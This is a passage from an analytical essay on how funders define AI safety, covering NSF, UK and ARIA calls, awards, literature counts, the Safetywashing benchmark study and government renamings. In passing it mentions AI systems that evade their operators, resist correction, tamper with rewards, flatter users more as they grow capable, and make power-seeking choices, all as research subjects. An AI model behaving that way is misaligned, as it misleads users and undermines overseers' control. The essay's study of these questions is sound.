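By contrast, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021) invited proposals for large institutes under six themes, including "Trustworthy AI", and planned to fund about one institute on that theme with $16 million to $20 million. NSF wrote that applicants on this theme "must" cover three dimensions: the theory of trust (including what makes people trust a machine and whether they should), the construction of trustworthy systems, and ethics and the effects on society. It also asked them to integrate all three in one framework, so a bundle of separate projects would fail.

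Within this test, NSF listed eight optional topics, including safety, fairness, privacy and explainability, and said that more attention to them was "welcome". An institute could therefore satisfy all three required dimensions without doing anything on safety. It could also study very advanced AI, since NSF observed that as researchers pursue general AI, the requirements for trusting a machine begin to resemble those for trusting a person.

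A test like this one, which requires applicants to meet every criterion, excludes most ordinary machine learning work, but it also excludes specialists in catastrophic risk. A team of five mathematicians who write proofs about shutdown procedures would fail because it has no social scientists and no farm, hospital or court in which to apply its ideas, and NSF required a domain of use. The test favors broad teams, which suit a $20 million institute better than a small grant. NSF did not repeat the theme in its next round of institutes, for which *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* lists astronomy, materials research and "Strengthening AI".

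### Two narrower programmes in Britain

The Alignment Project is a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project should address either of two challenges. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems may attempt them. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

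A proposal to this programme needs to address only one of two items, but the programme is still narrow because both are rare. Hardly anyone who improves a loan model or a speech recogniser works on either. "Collective security" is undefined, so applicants have some room to interpret it, but the harm must be large and the system must be capable of attempting something dangerous.

The institute surrounded this clause with welcoming language. It encouraged researchers who saw connections between their work and the two challenges to submit a proposal, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells people who are unsure whether they are in scope to apply and let the institute decide. The institute also wanted people from other fields who had never considered the problem. Such an invitation brings in more applications without widening what counts as safety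 research, provided that somebody enforces the scope afterwards. The institute planned to do this in two stages. Applicants first sent a short outline for assessors to judge. Relevance to the project's objectives was the first criterion listed, followed by feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team. Those who got through then worked with a specialist for four weeks to improve their full proposals.

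At the final stage, each funder in the coalition could score the full applications by its own criteria, which the guidance does not specify. Applications are now closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The UK AI Security Institute has written a much wider clause for another of its funds, the *AISI Challenge Fund*, which it describes as "broadly constructed" to support many kinds of project that contribute to safe AI development. Both funds belong to one organisation with one mission, so the difference between them reflects a choice of wording rather than a different belief about what safety is.

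Britain's other narrow programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that pays for ambitious, high-risk research. Its May call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for cybersecurity work. It will fund three to six teams to build important software, such as programs that control access to a power company's network, and to prove mathematically that an attacker cannot make it misbehave. A computer must check each proof. Teams must use AI to produce the software and the proofs, and a separate team of hired attackers will then try to break what they build.

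ARIA states five kinds of project that it does not want:

- projects without meaningful formal assurances, meaning mathematical guarantees
- projects whose claims of assurance are vague, inflated or poorly scoped
- projects with only marginal value for defence
- projects with no plausible route to real use
- projects that build tools and secure nothing

Any one of these is enough to disqualify an application, and ARIA says it will reject clearly out-of-scope proposals before the full review. The second item is unusual because it makes exaggeration a reason for exclusion. NSF had asked applicants to define safety precisely but did not warn that inflated claims would count against them.

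A funding call can set a narrow test and still fund work outside the narrow sense of "AI safety", as ARIA's 2026 call does. ARIA's older projects under the programme include work on describing AI agents and their surroundings mathematically, so that people can verify what the agents will do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes a pivot towards a broader set of mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, in response to the rapid advance of AI. In the 2026 call, AI mostly appears as a tool for defenders and a weapon for attackers. One suggested target is protecting AI systems themselves, including against theft of their internal parameters, but a team could win £3 million by securing an ordinary web server without ever studying whether anyone can control an AI. NSF had excluded this kind of work, defence against adversaries, from its safety programme.

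### The drone proposal in five versions

The engineer's first draft reads: "We will make a crop-disease classifier more accurate in fog and rain." It has a clear aim and would probably help farmers. The table shows what she would have to add for each call. The added sentences are invented, but each meets a specific requirement in the call's text.

| Call | Sentences the engineer would need to add | What happens to the project |
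|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | "Safe means that the system misses at most 5 per cent of diseased plants or else declines to answer." "This holds when visibility exceeds 50 metres." "Farmers will act on the result without checking it, so a missed infection can destroy a crop." "Our software will measure the miss rate in simulated fog, and we will confirm it on a real drone." "The method applies to any outdoor vision system." | It stays the same in subject but becomes more rigorous |
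| European Commission, Explainable and Robust AI | "The project contributes to the first outcome, robustness." "It supports the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI." "A social scientist will examine whether the system serves small farms as well as large ones." "We will take part in the innovation challenge and share our results." | It gains partners and tasks; the classifier work hardly changes |
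| NSF, Trustworthy AI institute | "We will develop a theory of when people should trust automated advice, build systems that follow it, and study who gains and loses when farms adopt them." | It becomes one small part of an institute |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | "We will adapt our fog detector to recognise when an AI agent is behaving unlike it did in training, and test it on agents that try to evade their operators." | It keeps one technique and drops the potatoes |
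| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | "We will use AI to build drone control software, and prove by machine that no network message can give an intruder command of the aircraft." "Manufacturers of other drones have agreed to adopt it." | It becomes a different project |

The European call would require the least change to her project. Most of the new sentences in that proposal describe what she already intended to do or add people and meetings around it, although the competition is severe and she would need a consortium from several countries. NSF's safety call requires more new research. She has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, find out where the classifier stops being reliable, and train it to decline to answer when it is uncertain. A farmer would be better off with that version than with the first draft, so the required sections improved the research.

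They did not bring it any closer to catastrophic risk. One could reply that recognising unfamiliar conditions is useful well beyond potatoes, and that a more capable AI will also need to detect situations it can't handle. This is a reasonable argument, but NSF never required the engineer to make it. The Alignment Project would require her to make it in writing, with an experiment to support it.

NSF could have required it by adding one sentence. In the Rationale section, each author already had to explain why the safety properties were critical to *the system*, and finding blight is critical to a drone that looks for potato blight. If NSF had asked why the properties were critical to preventing large-scale harm, or to keeping control of more capable systems, the engineer would have had to write the Alignment Project's sentence or apply elsewhere. The bank's researchers would have faced the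 same choice. Their work on biased lending is much more important than detecting potato blight, and an agency that wants to keep them has to say so in its scope clause.

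## What has been funded and published under the labels

If scope clauses work as the arithmetic suggests, a programme with an open-ended definition of safety should fund a wide mix of work, with catastrophic risk a small part of it. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a fair test because its first awards are public and its call was stricter than most about work that only improves accuracy.

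### The first safety awards

In 2023 NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects and summarised each in a sentence or two. It did not classify them by subject, so the classification below is only one reading of those summaries. It places each project under the subject that takes up most of its summary.

| Main subject | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other controlled machines | Princeton (a supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes); Virginia Tech and Berkeley (power systems in rare events); Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State (guarantees for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward); Pennsylvania (reinforcement learning from logical specifications); Illinois and South Carolina (adapting to unexpected obstacles); Pennsylvania and Berkeley (learning in unknown environments); Virginia (stress tests for self-driving cars); Nebraska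 and Augusta (verification of autonomous systems) | 8 |
| Language models and other generative AI | Harvard (assurances that systems keep to their intended behaviour); UCLA and Illinois (safety constraints on what a model generates) | 2 |
| Robustness of machine learning in general | Wisconsin (detecting data unlike the training data) | 1 |
| Interpretability | None | 0 |
| Unintended objectives | None | 0 |

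Some of these placements are debatable. The Harvard team's title refers to a theory of generative AI safety "Near and Long Term", and a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal has strayed from its intended behaviour, so the project could go under unintended objectives. The UCLA and Illinois team hopes to prevent discrimination and to align AI with human values, so its project might count as fairness or as alignment. The Wisconsin method could work for robots as well as chatbots, and the Michigan group's theory is not limited to robots. Sorting by property instead of type of machine would make robustness the largest group, because at least five of the 11 teams mainly want systems to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

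On a generous reading, two of the 11 projects bear on catastrophic risk, and on a strict reading none does. No project is mainly about fairness or privacy either, so the dispute over whether bias researchers took over the word "safety" has little to do with this money. Most of it went to safety in the older engineering sense of keeping machines from hitting people.

The University of Pennsylvania's kitchen robot is typical. According to GRASP Lab's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the team planned to write rules in a logical language, show the robot pictures of what "boil water" and "don't spill" look like, and let it learn to cook pasta within those rules. The robot would monitor its own work, and the researchers would set up kitchens designed to make it fail. Dinesh Jayaraman, a team member, hoped his mother could have such a robot at home in ten years. The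 four researchers already belonged to the university's centre for trustworthy AI, and two of them collaborated on robotics.

Pennsylvania's other project shows how freely applicants could interpret the call. NSF wanted "end-to-end" safety, which most people would take to mean a guarantee for the whole system and not just its parts. Nikolai Matni told Mallon (2023) that his team took the phrase to mean the whole cycle of designing a system, deploying it and learning from what went wrong. Their test case is a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue mission. The robot learns little from most of its data, which come from walking on flat ground, but it learns a lot from one slip on a patch of oil. The team wants a theory of which data are worth collecting for safety.

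Control engineers did well probably more because of the call's compulsory requirements than its open definition of safety, which let in nearly everyone else too. Applicants had to define safety precisely enough to prove or test it, then validate their methods on real systems. People who build robots and prove theorems about them do this routinely, but few academics could have done it for language models in May 2023, when the first proposals were due. The awards are also consistent with hardly anyone having applied to study loss of control. NSF's list of winners is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

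Open Philanthropy had recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for this programme, a quarter of the $20 million on offer, under its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A donor with a fairly narrow reason for giving therefore supported a programme that mostly paid for safer robots. NSF said openly that its notions of safety were broad, so this was not conceptual stretching on its part. Open Philanthropy was not misled either, since it was a partner in the call. It may have thought that methods for guaranteeing a robot's behaviour would be useful later for more capable systems.

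### Later awards and "trustworthy" AI

The second round of awards, which began in autumn 2024, is harder to survey because the details are scattered across university news pages and CPS-VO, an online directory of research on computer-controlled physical systems. Three projects are easy to identify. One, at Purdue, is about finding and repairing faults in self-driving vehicles that nearly crash.

Another project, shared by Georgia Tech and Cornell, combines controllers that use an explicit model of a machine with ones that learn without a model. In *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) promise a monitor that looks for unsafe behaviour and a learning method guaranteed to settle within a set time. Georgia Tech's share was $400,000, according to the university's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve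 Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The project's public abstract opens with the statement that learning-enabled systems "have been rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities", which is almost the wording NSF had used to announce its first awards. That description fits large language models, whose growth had alarmed people, better than it fits a flight controller.

The third project does concern language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to two professors at the University of Illinois, who will measure how often a model invents facts or contradicts itself. One of their three goals is "Alignment Safety", by which they mean matching a model's answers to what the user wants, particularly by avoiding falsehoods. Krueger had regarded "alignment" as the term more specific to extinction, but in this project it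 covers a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong diagnosis.

Three projects are too few to show a trend, but the award winners have described their own backgrounds. They met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, and most came from control theory, research on computer-controlled machines, or formal methods (the mathematics of proving that software behaves as specified), according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Rajeev Alur, who leads the kitchen project, organised the workshop and invited specialists in language models and learning theory to widen the discussion.

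The participants could not settle on one definition of safety. For some it meant that a small drone never touches the ceiling, and for others that a system resists attackers or that people can understand its reasoning. They noted that programmers use the word for a kind of error-checking in programming languages, and that in generative AI it could mean "no hallucinations". Another definition was "avoiding catastrophic failures", but the largest-scale example they gave was a fleet of self-driving cars that all make the same mistake. One of the workshop's four discussion groups dealt with attacks and defences, which NSF's call had ruled out.

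A programme with the other label had even looser aims. Drexel Magazine reports on a pilot by NSF and the Department of Energy for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, evidently the one that Executive Order 14110 had requested. It had five goals:

- testing and validating systems
- improving accuracy and reliability
- increasing privacy and interpretability
- reducing vulnerability to attacks
- advancing models that fit societal values and safety concerns

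Improving accuracy was enough to qualify here, unlike in NSF's safety call. Yet the Drexel University project described in the magazine uses brain-inspired learning methods to make large language models more transparent and easier to oversee. That is closer to the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI than the pasta-cooking robot is. One project can't represent the programme, but it shows that a programme with a looser label may still fund more relevant work.

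### A review of 383 papers

Researchers also call their papers safety research without having won a safety grant. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed the academic literature on AI safety up to November 2023 and found that it dealt mostly with the failings of current systems.

They searched two large databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI, such as "machine learning"; a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"; and a word from a long list about the life of a system, such as "model", "system", "data" or "train". Few papers on machine learning avoid all the words on that last list, so the beginnings "safe", "robust" and "align" effectively defined safety.

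The search found 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, or 14 per cent. They added their own keywords to each paper's existing ones and grouped the papers by the risk they addressed, developing the categories as they read.

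Eight types of risk emerged, here from the most common to the least:

- noise and outliers in the data
- lack of monitoring, which includes research on explaining what a model does
- misspecified systems, including those with the wrong requirements
- lack of control enforcement, including goals that do not match human preferences
- unsafe exploration, when a system tries dangerous actions while learning
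- adversarial attacks
- conditions that change over time
- undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction, tamper with their own rewards or threaten human existence

The last and smallest category is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, though it doesn't contain all such work, since papers on systems that develop their own goals are classified under control enforcement. By method, the largest group of papers proposed and tested algorithms, about a tenth offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, and relatively few tested physical robots in the real world.

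Some of this pattern may come from the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics. A classifier is robust if a few mislabelled photographs do not make it much less accurate, and researchers were working on that long before anyone worried about AI safety. A search that includes "robust" will therefore find many papers on noise and outliers, which turned out to be the largest category. "Align" also finds papers on lining up medical images. The search did not include "fair", "bias", "privacy", "catastrophe" or "existential", so papers on those subjects were included only if they used one of the three chosen word beginnings or were found through citations.

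The reading stage removed some of the irrelevant papers, because every paper kept had to state a need for safe AI. But like a scope clause, this test depends on what researchers write. A paper by the engineer with the potato drone would match the search terms "machine learning", "robust" and "model". To pass the reading stage, it would also need a sentence about safety and a claim that her method works beyond potatoes, both of which she has already written for NSF.

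Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also searched mainly peer-reviewed papers, which pushed the result in the same direction because much research on loss of control first appears as preprints, company reports or posts on specialist forums. They acknowledge this and advise caution. Their review is good evidence that hundreds of published papers pursue safety without mentioning extinction, which is enough to support their case for an inclusive field, but it is weak evidence about proportions. They promised to release their annotated papers and code, so somebody could drop "robust" and see how much of the largest category is left.

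### Safety as a share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts papers on a far larger scale. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote rules that predicted the labels, and used the rules to train a classifier, which they ran on all the English-language AI articles in their collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of AI research. The annual number grew by 312 per cent over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

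The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's AI safety page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10 per cent of all AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million. On these figures, AI safety makes up about 2.8 per cent of AI research. Because ETO rounded the percentages, the true share could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 3 per cent. ETO also improved its underlying data between editions, so the rise from 2 per cent may not be real growth.

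AI safety's share of AI research depends on whose papers one counts. Semafor, reporting on ETO's first edition, put it at 2 per cent worldwide but 5 per cent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. The share depends even more on the definition. ETO counts research that focuses on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real use "with minimal adverse side effects", and says this definition is broad by design.

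That definition has no minimum scale of harm and does not require the system to be advanced. Studies of bias in the bank's loan model count, because ETO assumes that nobody intends a credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally. A study of the potato drone counts if its main subject is robustness to fog. Studies of adversarial attacks and of monitoring and control also count. Most work on privacy does not, although privacy is on NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics. A paper on how AI might eventually destabilise governments does not count either, because the effect is too indirect. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes data poisoning, fairness and explainable machine learning among its notable clusters of safety research.

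ETO does not report how many of the 56,000 articles concern catastrophic risk. If one in ten did, they would make up 0.28 per cent of AI research, and if one in 50 did, less than 0.06 per cent. These fractions are hypothetical, but they show why "2 per cent of AI research is about safety" is a poor guide to how many people study loss of control. Someone who cites the 2 per cent to argue that governments neglect the problem could be overstating current effort many times over.

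Because safety articles are rare, a small classifier error rate can also inflate their count substantially. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the unrelated articles among the 2 million it sorted, nearly 20,000 of the 56,000 articles it labelled as safety research would be false entries. ETO warns that its model produces some false positives and that readers should treat the numbers as estimates.

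A definition based on real-world use also yields a small share, though of a different set of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 per cent of the corporate papers it reviewed, and 6 per cent of the academic ones, dealt with high-stakes matters after a system's release, such as persuasion, medical and financial advice, or legal liability. By this standard, a proof about shutdown procedures or a more robust image classifier would do little to fill that gap. The review also found that research on ethics and bias now came only from universities.

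### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

A count of papers does not show whether the research makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined that question using benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. Nine of the 12 authors belonged to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The team suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a larger model, get a higher safety score and advertise it as progress on safety.

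They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to give each test a weight, choosing the weights that made the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. Each model's total is its capability score. This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

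Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 per cent low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average.

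| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the model's answers (alignment) | MT-Bench | 79% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Supervising AI on questions too hard for the supervisor | GPQA | 78% |
| | QuALITY | 89% |
| Bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
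| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Discrimination in decisions such as approving a loan | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |

Most benchmarks whose scores rose with capability tested knowledge or measured which answers people preferred. The others tested how a model tends to behave. More capable models flattered their users more, so they did worse on the test for flattery. The result was partly unfavourable to the team, because the ETHICS benchmark, which had one of the highest correlations with capability, was earlier work led by one of its members, Dan Hendrycks.

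The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70 per cent of the questions it answers with 70 per cent confidence. Ren and colleagues applied two common measures of calibration to the same language test. The root mean square calibration error had only a 20 per cent correlation with accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation because it also rewards correct answers. Two teams could therefore both report on calibration in good faith, but only the team using the root mean square error would be measuring something separate from general progress.

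These results do not match the division between the broad and narrow senses of "AI safety". All three bias benchmarks in the table had low or negative correlations with capability, while the benchmarks for supervising superhuman AI, a priority for people worried about loss of control, had some of the highest. However, a version of the BBQ bias test with unambiguous questions had a 77 per cent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind had reported that version as a safety metric, although the test's designers had included it only for contrast.

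A correlation describes the benchmark, not the research behind it. A technique for supervising a very capable model could be valuable even if researchers have tested it only on GPQA, and a benchmark with a low correlation may be measuring nothing useful. The middling figures are also uncertain because they are based on 26 models. By the usual approximation, the 33 per cent measured for discrimination is compatible with a true value from about zero to the low 60s. That range assumes the models are independent, which models from the same family are not.

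The study is now dated. Its strongest models, such as Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, came out in early 2024. Today's systems are far more capable and often work for hours as agents, which most of the study's question-and-answer tests do not measure. Anyone relying on a single figure would first have to repeat the calculation. The study's concern is still current. Both Fearnley and Habli's paper and the Singapore agenda addressed it in 2025, but neither adopted a numerical test. Ren and colleagues had recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which a funding agency could easily require of applicants. The requirement would suit the Illinois team that measures invented facts, because a larger model might improve on the team's measures without any safety research.

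### What research on catastrophic risk has borrowed

Some work that looks irrelevant to catastrophic risk is useful for reducing it. The best example is verification, the subject of the Nebraska and Augusta project. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a new language for stating what an autonomous system must do and with what probability, with uses in vehicles, robots and factories. People who want mathematical guarantees for far more powerful AI need such languages too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a general framework for such guarantees, cites earlier work on finding failures in computer-controlled machines with learning components and the plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. It also cites a paper on the limits of training AI from human feedback, whose authors include Krueger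 and the roboticists Anca Dragan and Dorsa Sadigh.

Interpretability has a similar history. Researchers who look inside language models for signs of deception call their work mechanistic interpretability, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that related methods have existed since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI". The 2019 American research plan listed a Pentagon programme on explainable AI under ethics, not safety, and an official who funded only projects that mentioned loss of control would have missed that programme.

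Techniques for inferring what people want from their behavior are older still. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed citations from 11 papers, one of which is a 2000 study of such algorithms, published long before governments had a budget for AI safety. The method later became a standard approach to teaching AI systems human values, which was one of the four tasks in the 2016 research plan.

These examples count against any simple claim that broad programmes waste money meant for catastrophic risk. But a citation shows only that someone found a paper worth mentioning, not that its method works on the systems people fear. Participants in the NSF workshop said, for instance, that formal verification has "serious scalability challenges" and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an answer is deceptive. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of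 Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) lists small neural networks and compressed ones among the Augusta team's progress. Such networks are sensible for a drone but very different from a large language model. The examples are also all successes chosen in hindsight. Judging whether broad funding is a good way to find them would require knowing how many robustness and explainability projects led nowhere, and what the same money would have produced under a narrow call.

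### Comparing broad and narrow calls

None of these studies compares similar calls with broad and narrow wording, which would directly test whether wording changes what gets funded. An agency could run such a test fairly cheaply by issuing two calls in the same year with the same budget, deadline and reviewers. One call would be open to any work on the safety of AI systems, and the other would be limited to work on large-scale harm or loss of control. Readers who did not know which call each proposal came from would then judge each project's topic and quality.

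NSF's two rounds are no substitute because both used the same call, so any difference between them reflects the applicants, the reviewers or the times. Britain offers a closer substitute because the AI Security Institute has run both the broadly worded Challenge Fund and the narrow Alignment Project. But the two funds also differ in other ways, including their backers and the size and kind of work they called for, and researchers would choose between them for all those reasons.

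Rejected proposals are also missing, because agencies normally keep them confidential. Two awards out of 11, on a generous count, would be a strong result for catastrophic risk if NSF received 300 proposals on robots and three on loss of control, but a poor one if it received 50 on loss of control. Agencies could publish how many proposals they received on each subject without naming anyone.

It would also help to compare the 11 winning teams' earlier papers with their funded work, to see whether the safety programme had changed the direction of their research or only its title. Rip and Voß could not measure this distinction for sustainability. The Pennsylvania researchers were already working on robots and trustworthy AI, so they may have done something similar anyway, but perhaps would not have built a mock kitchen to make the robot fail.

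## What changes when a government replaces the label

Since early 2025 the British and American governments have renamed several existing programmes. Much of the staff and many of the methods carried over, so comparing a programme before and after the change gives some idea of how the old name affected the work. The comparison is rough, because officials who rename a programme have usually changed their minds about its work too. Nobody has compared two funding calls that differ only in their wording.

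Suppose an agency's "Safe AI" programme funds a study of bias in the bank's loan model, a study of whether operators can shut down an advanced system, and the drone that photographs potatoes in fog. If officials rename the programme "Secure AI", they might end the loan study because it doesn't deal with attacks. They might keep all three projects and let the researchers rewrite their abstracts. Or they might keep all three and add a project to guard a chip factory against spies, which would make "secure" an umbrella term too. A single renaming can also combine these changes, dropping one concern, keeping another and adding a third.

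### The British institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In its press release, the government said the institute would study threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

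Ministers had promised in the founding paper to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so dropping bias narrowed the institute's stated remit. But Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute can't have done much about bias in its first 15 months, and its work was already narrower than the founding paper had described.

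The press release did not list loss of control among the threats, but the institute kept working on it. Five months later it launched the Alignment Project, which is largely about that risk. Its researchers also kept studying how well chatbots persuade people and how many people turn to them for emotional support, although neither subject requires an attacker. When the name changed, the institute clearly lost one subject, bias, and gained another, ordinary crime, but most of its other work continued.

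In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, eight times the Alignment Project's initial funding. Removing the word "safety" evidently did not mean that ministers had lost interest. But the £120 million is for the institute as a whole, not specifically for research on loss of control.

### The American institute and its consortium

In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department planned to keep the word "safety" when it renamed the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Within a week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and in the same statement promised that the centre would hold commercial AI to national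 security standards. On 10 June, NIST's acting director presented the change under the heading "Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute" (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

The department still wanted the centre to test AI systems for risks involving cyber-attacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Work on catastrophic misuse thus continued under a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security", but the institute's original tasks on discrimination and privacy ended.

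By March 2026 the centre described its purpose mostly in terms of trade and rivalry. Its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed five focus areas in an update from NIST (2026): spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two concern harm, and the last concerns harm to American AI. Secure deployment could include testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons, but it could also include much ordinary computer security.

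NIST had set up a consortium of outside organisations to help its AI Safety Institute. In March 2025 the magazine *Wired* reported that a new version of the consortium's membership agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

In January 2025, President Trump issued an order that made American "global AI dominance" a national policy with three aims: human flourishing, a competitive economy and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Less than two months later, an agreement for scientists to sign repeated two of those aims from the order. Official phrases had passed from the White House to researchers in the same way under President Biden.

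The consortium nevertheless kept "AI Safety" in its name for another 14 months. The National (2026) reported that NIST dropped "Safety" on 29 May 2026 and connected the change to the president's AI Action Plan. In its announcement, NIST said the new name, the NIST AI Consortium, reflected "newly expanded goals". Members would now focus on innovation and adoption, working in six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI.

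Dropping "safety" from the consortium's name has made room for a wider range of work. An organisation that measures how much faster a chatbot makes office workers would fit the new goals, and one that tests whether a model deceives its operators could probably still join a group on evaluation. But officials had removed the safety vocabulary from the agreement more than a year before the renaming, which suggests that the new name confirmed an earlier decision and had little effect of its own. Axios suggested in 2025 that NIST's resources would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the institute's new name, which seems right.

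### A new meaning for "bias"

Officials still object to biased AI, but the kind of bias they object to has changed. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that prevents the government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A study of whether a loan model treats ethnic groups equally and a study of whether a chatbot favours a political party may both have "bias" in their titles and use some of the same statistics. In 2025 the chatbot study replaced the loan study as the better fit for American policy.

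For researchers who already had grants, the older vocabulary became a risk. Early in 2025 NSF staff checked current grants for words that might indicate a conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes. *The Washington Post* published examples from the list, including "women" and forms of the word "bias". Staff looked more closely at grants that contained a listed word, but did not end them automatically. In April NSF began terminating grants it considered out of line with its priorities, such as those for work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It had ended more than a thousand by early summer, and a court later ordered it to restore some of them.

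When officials use a list of suspect words to decide which grants to exclude, any one word is enough to attract attention, so each word they add catches more grants. If each of 50 words appeared in 2 per cent of abstracts, independently of the others, about 64 per cent of all abstracts would contain at least one. Such words tend to appear together, which would lower the share, but a long list of common words will still catch many grants that have nothing to do with its purpose. "Bias" is a particularly poor choice for AI research because statisticians use it for any systematic error in an estimate, and engineers use it for a constant that a neural network adds to its calculations.

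The bank's researchers could avoid the search without changing their project. They could replace "We will reduce bias in loan approvals", which contains the suspect word "bias", with "We will equalise error rates across groups of applicants". If many researchers revise their abstracts this way, later counts of fairness grants that rely on word searches will overstate the decline. But a team whose grant was terminated may have to stop work, whatever it calls the project. Separating the two effects would require comparing what the teams that kept their grants did before and after they changed their wording.

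### Interpretability and control in the Action Plan

While officials were removing "AI safety" from agreements, the White House endorsed several of the field's central subjects. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The plan observes that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to rely on in defence and other uses where lives are at stake. It recommends a programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness against attackers. It also recommends giving these subjects priority in the next national AI research plan.

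People who worry about losing control of AI had been asking for most of this. The 2023 research plan mentioned existential risk but proposed little research on it, while the Action Plan omitted the subject and named three fairly specific research areas. An applicant who wants to look inside a model for signs of deception can quote a better phrase from the Trump administration's document than from the Biden administration's. The Action Plan therefore mostly kept the research under another name and justified it by the need for reliability in military use.

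The wording still leaves room for other work. In AI safety research, "control" usually means preventing an AI system from causing serious harm even if it tries to, but to an engineer, a control system can be the equipment that keeps an aircraft level. NSF described its safety programme in far less ambiguous language and still gave most of its first awards to projects on robots and other machines. If DARPA used "AI control systems" in a call without defining it, the engineers who work on such machines could legitimately apply. The Action Plan also makes room for work on robustness against attackers, which NSF had expressly excluded from its safety programme.

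The plan itself committed no money, and politicians have since cited other parts of it. In its June 2026 list of the president's achievements on AI, the White House described the plan as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations.

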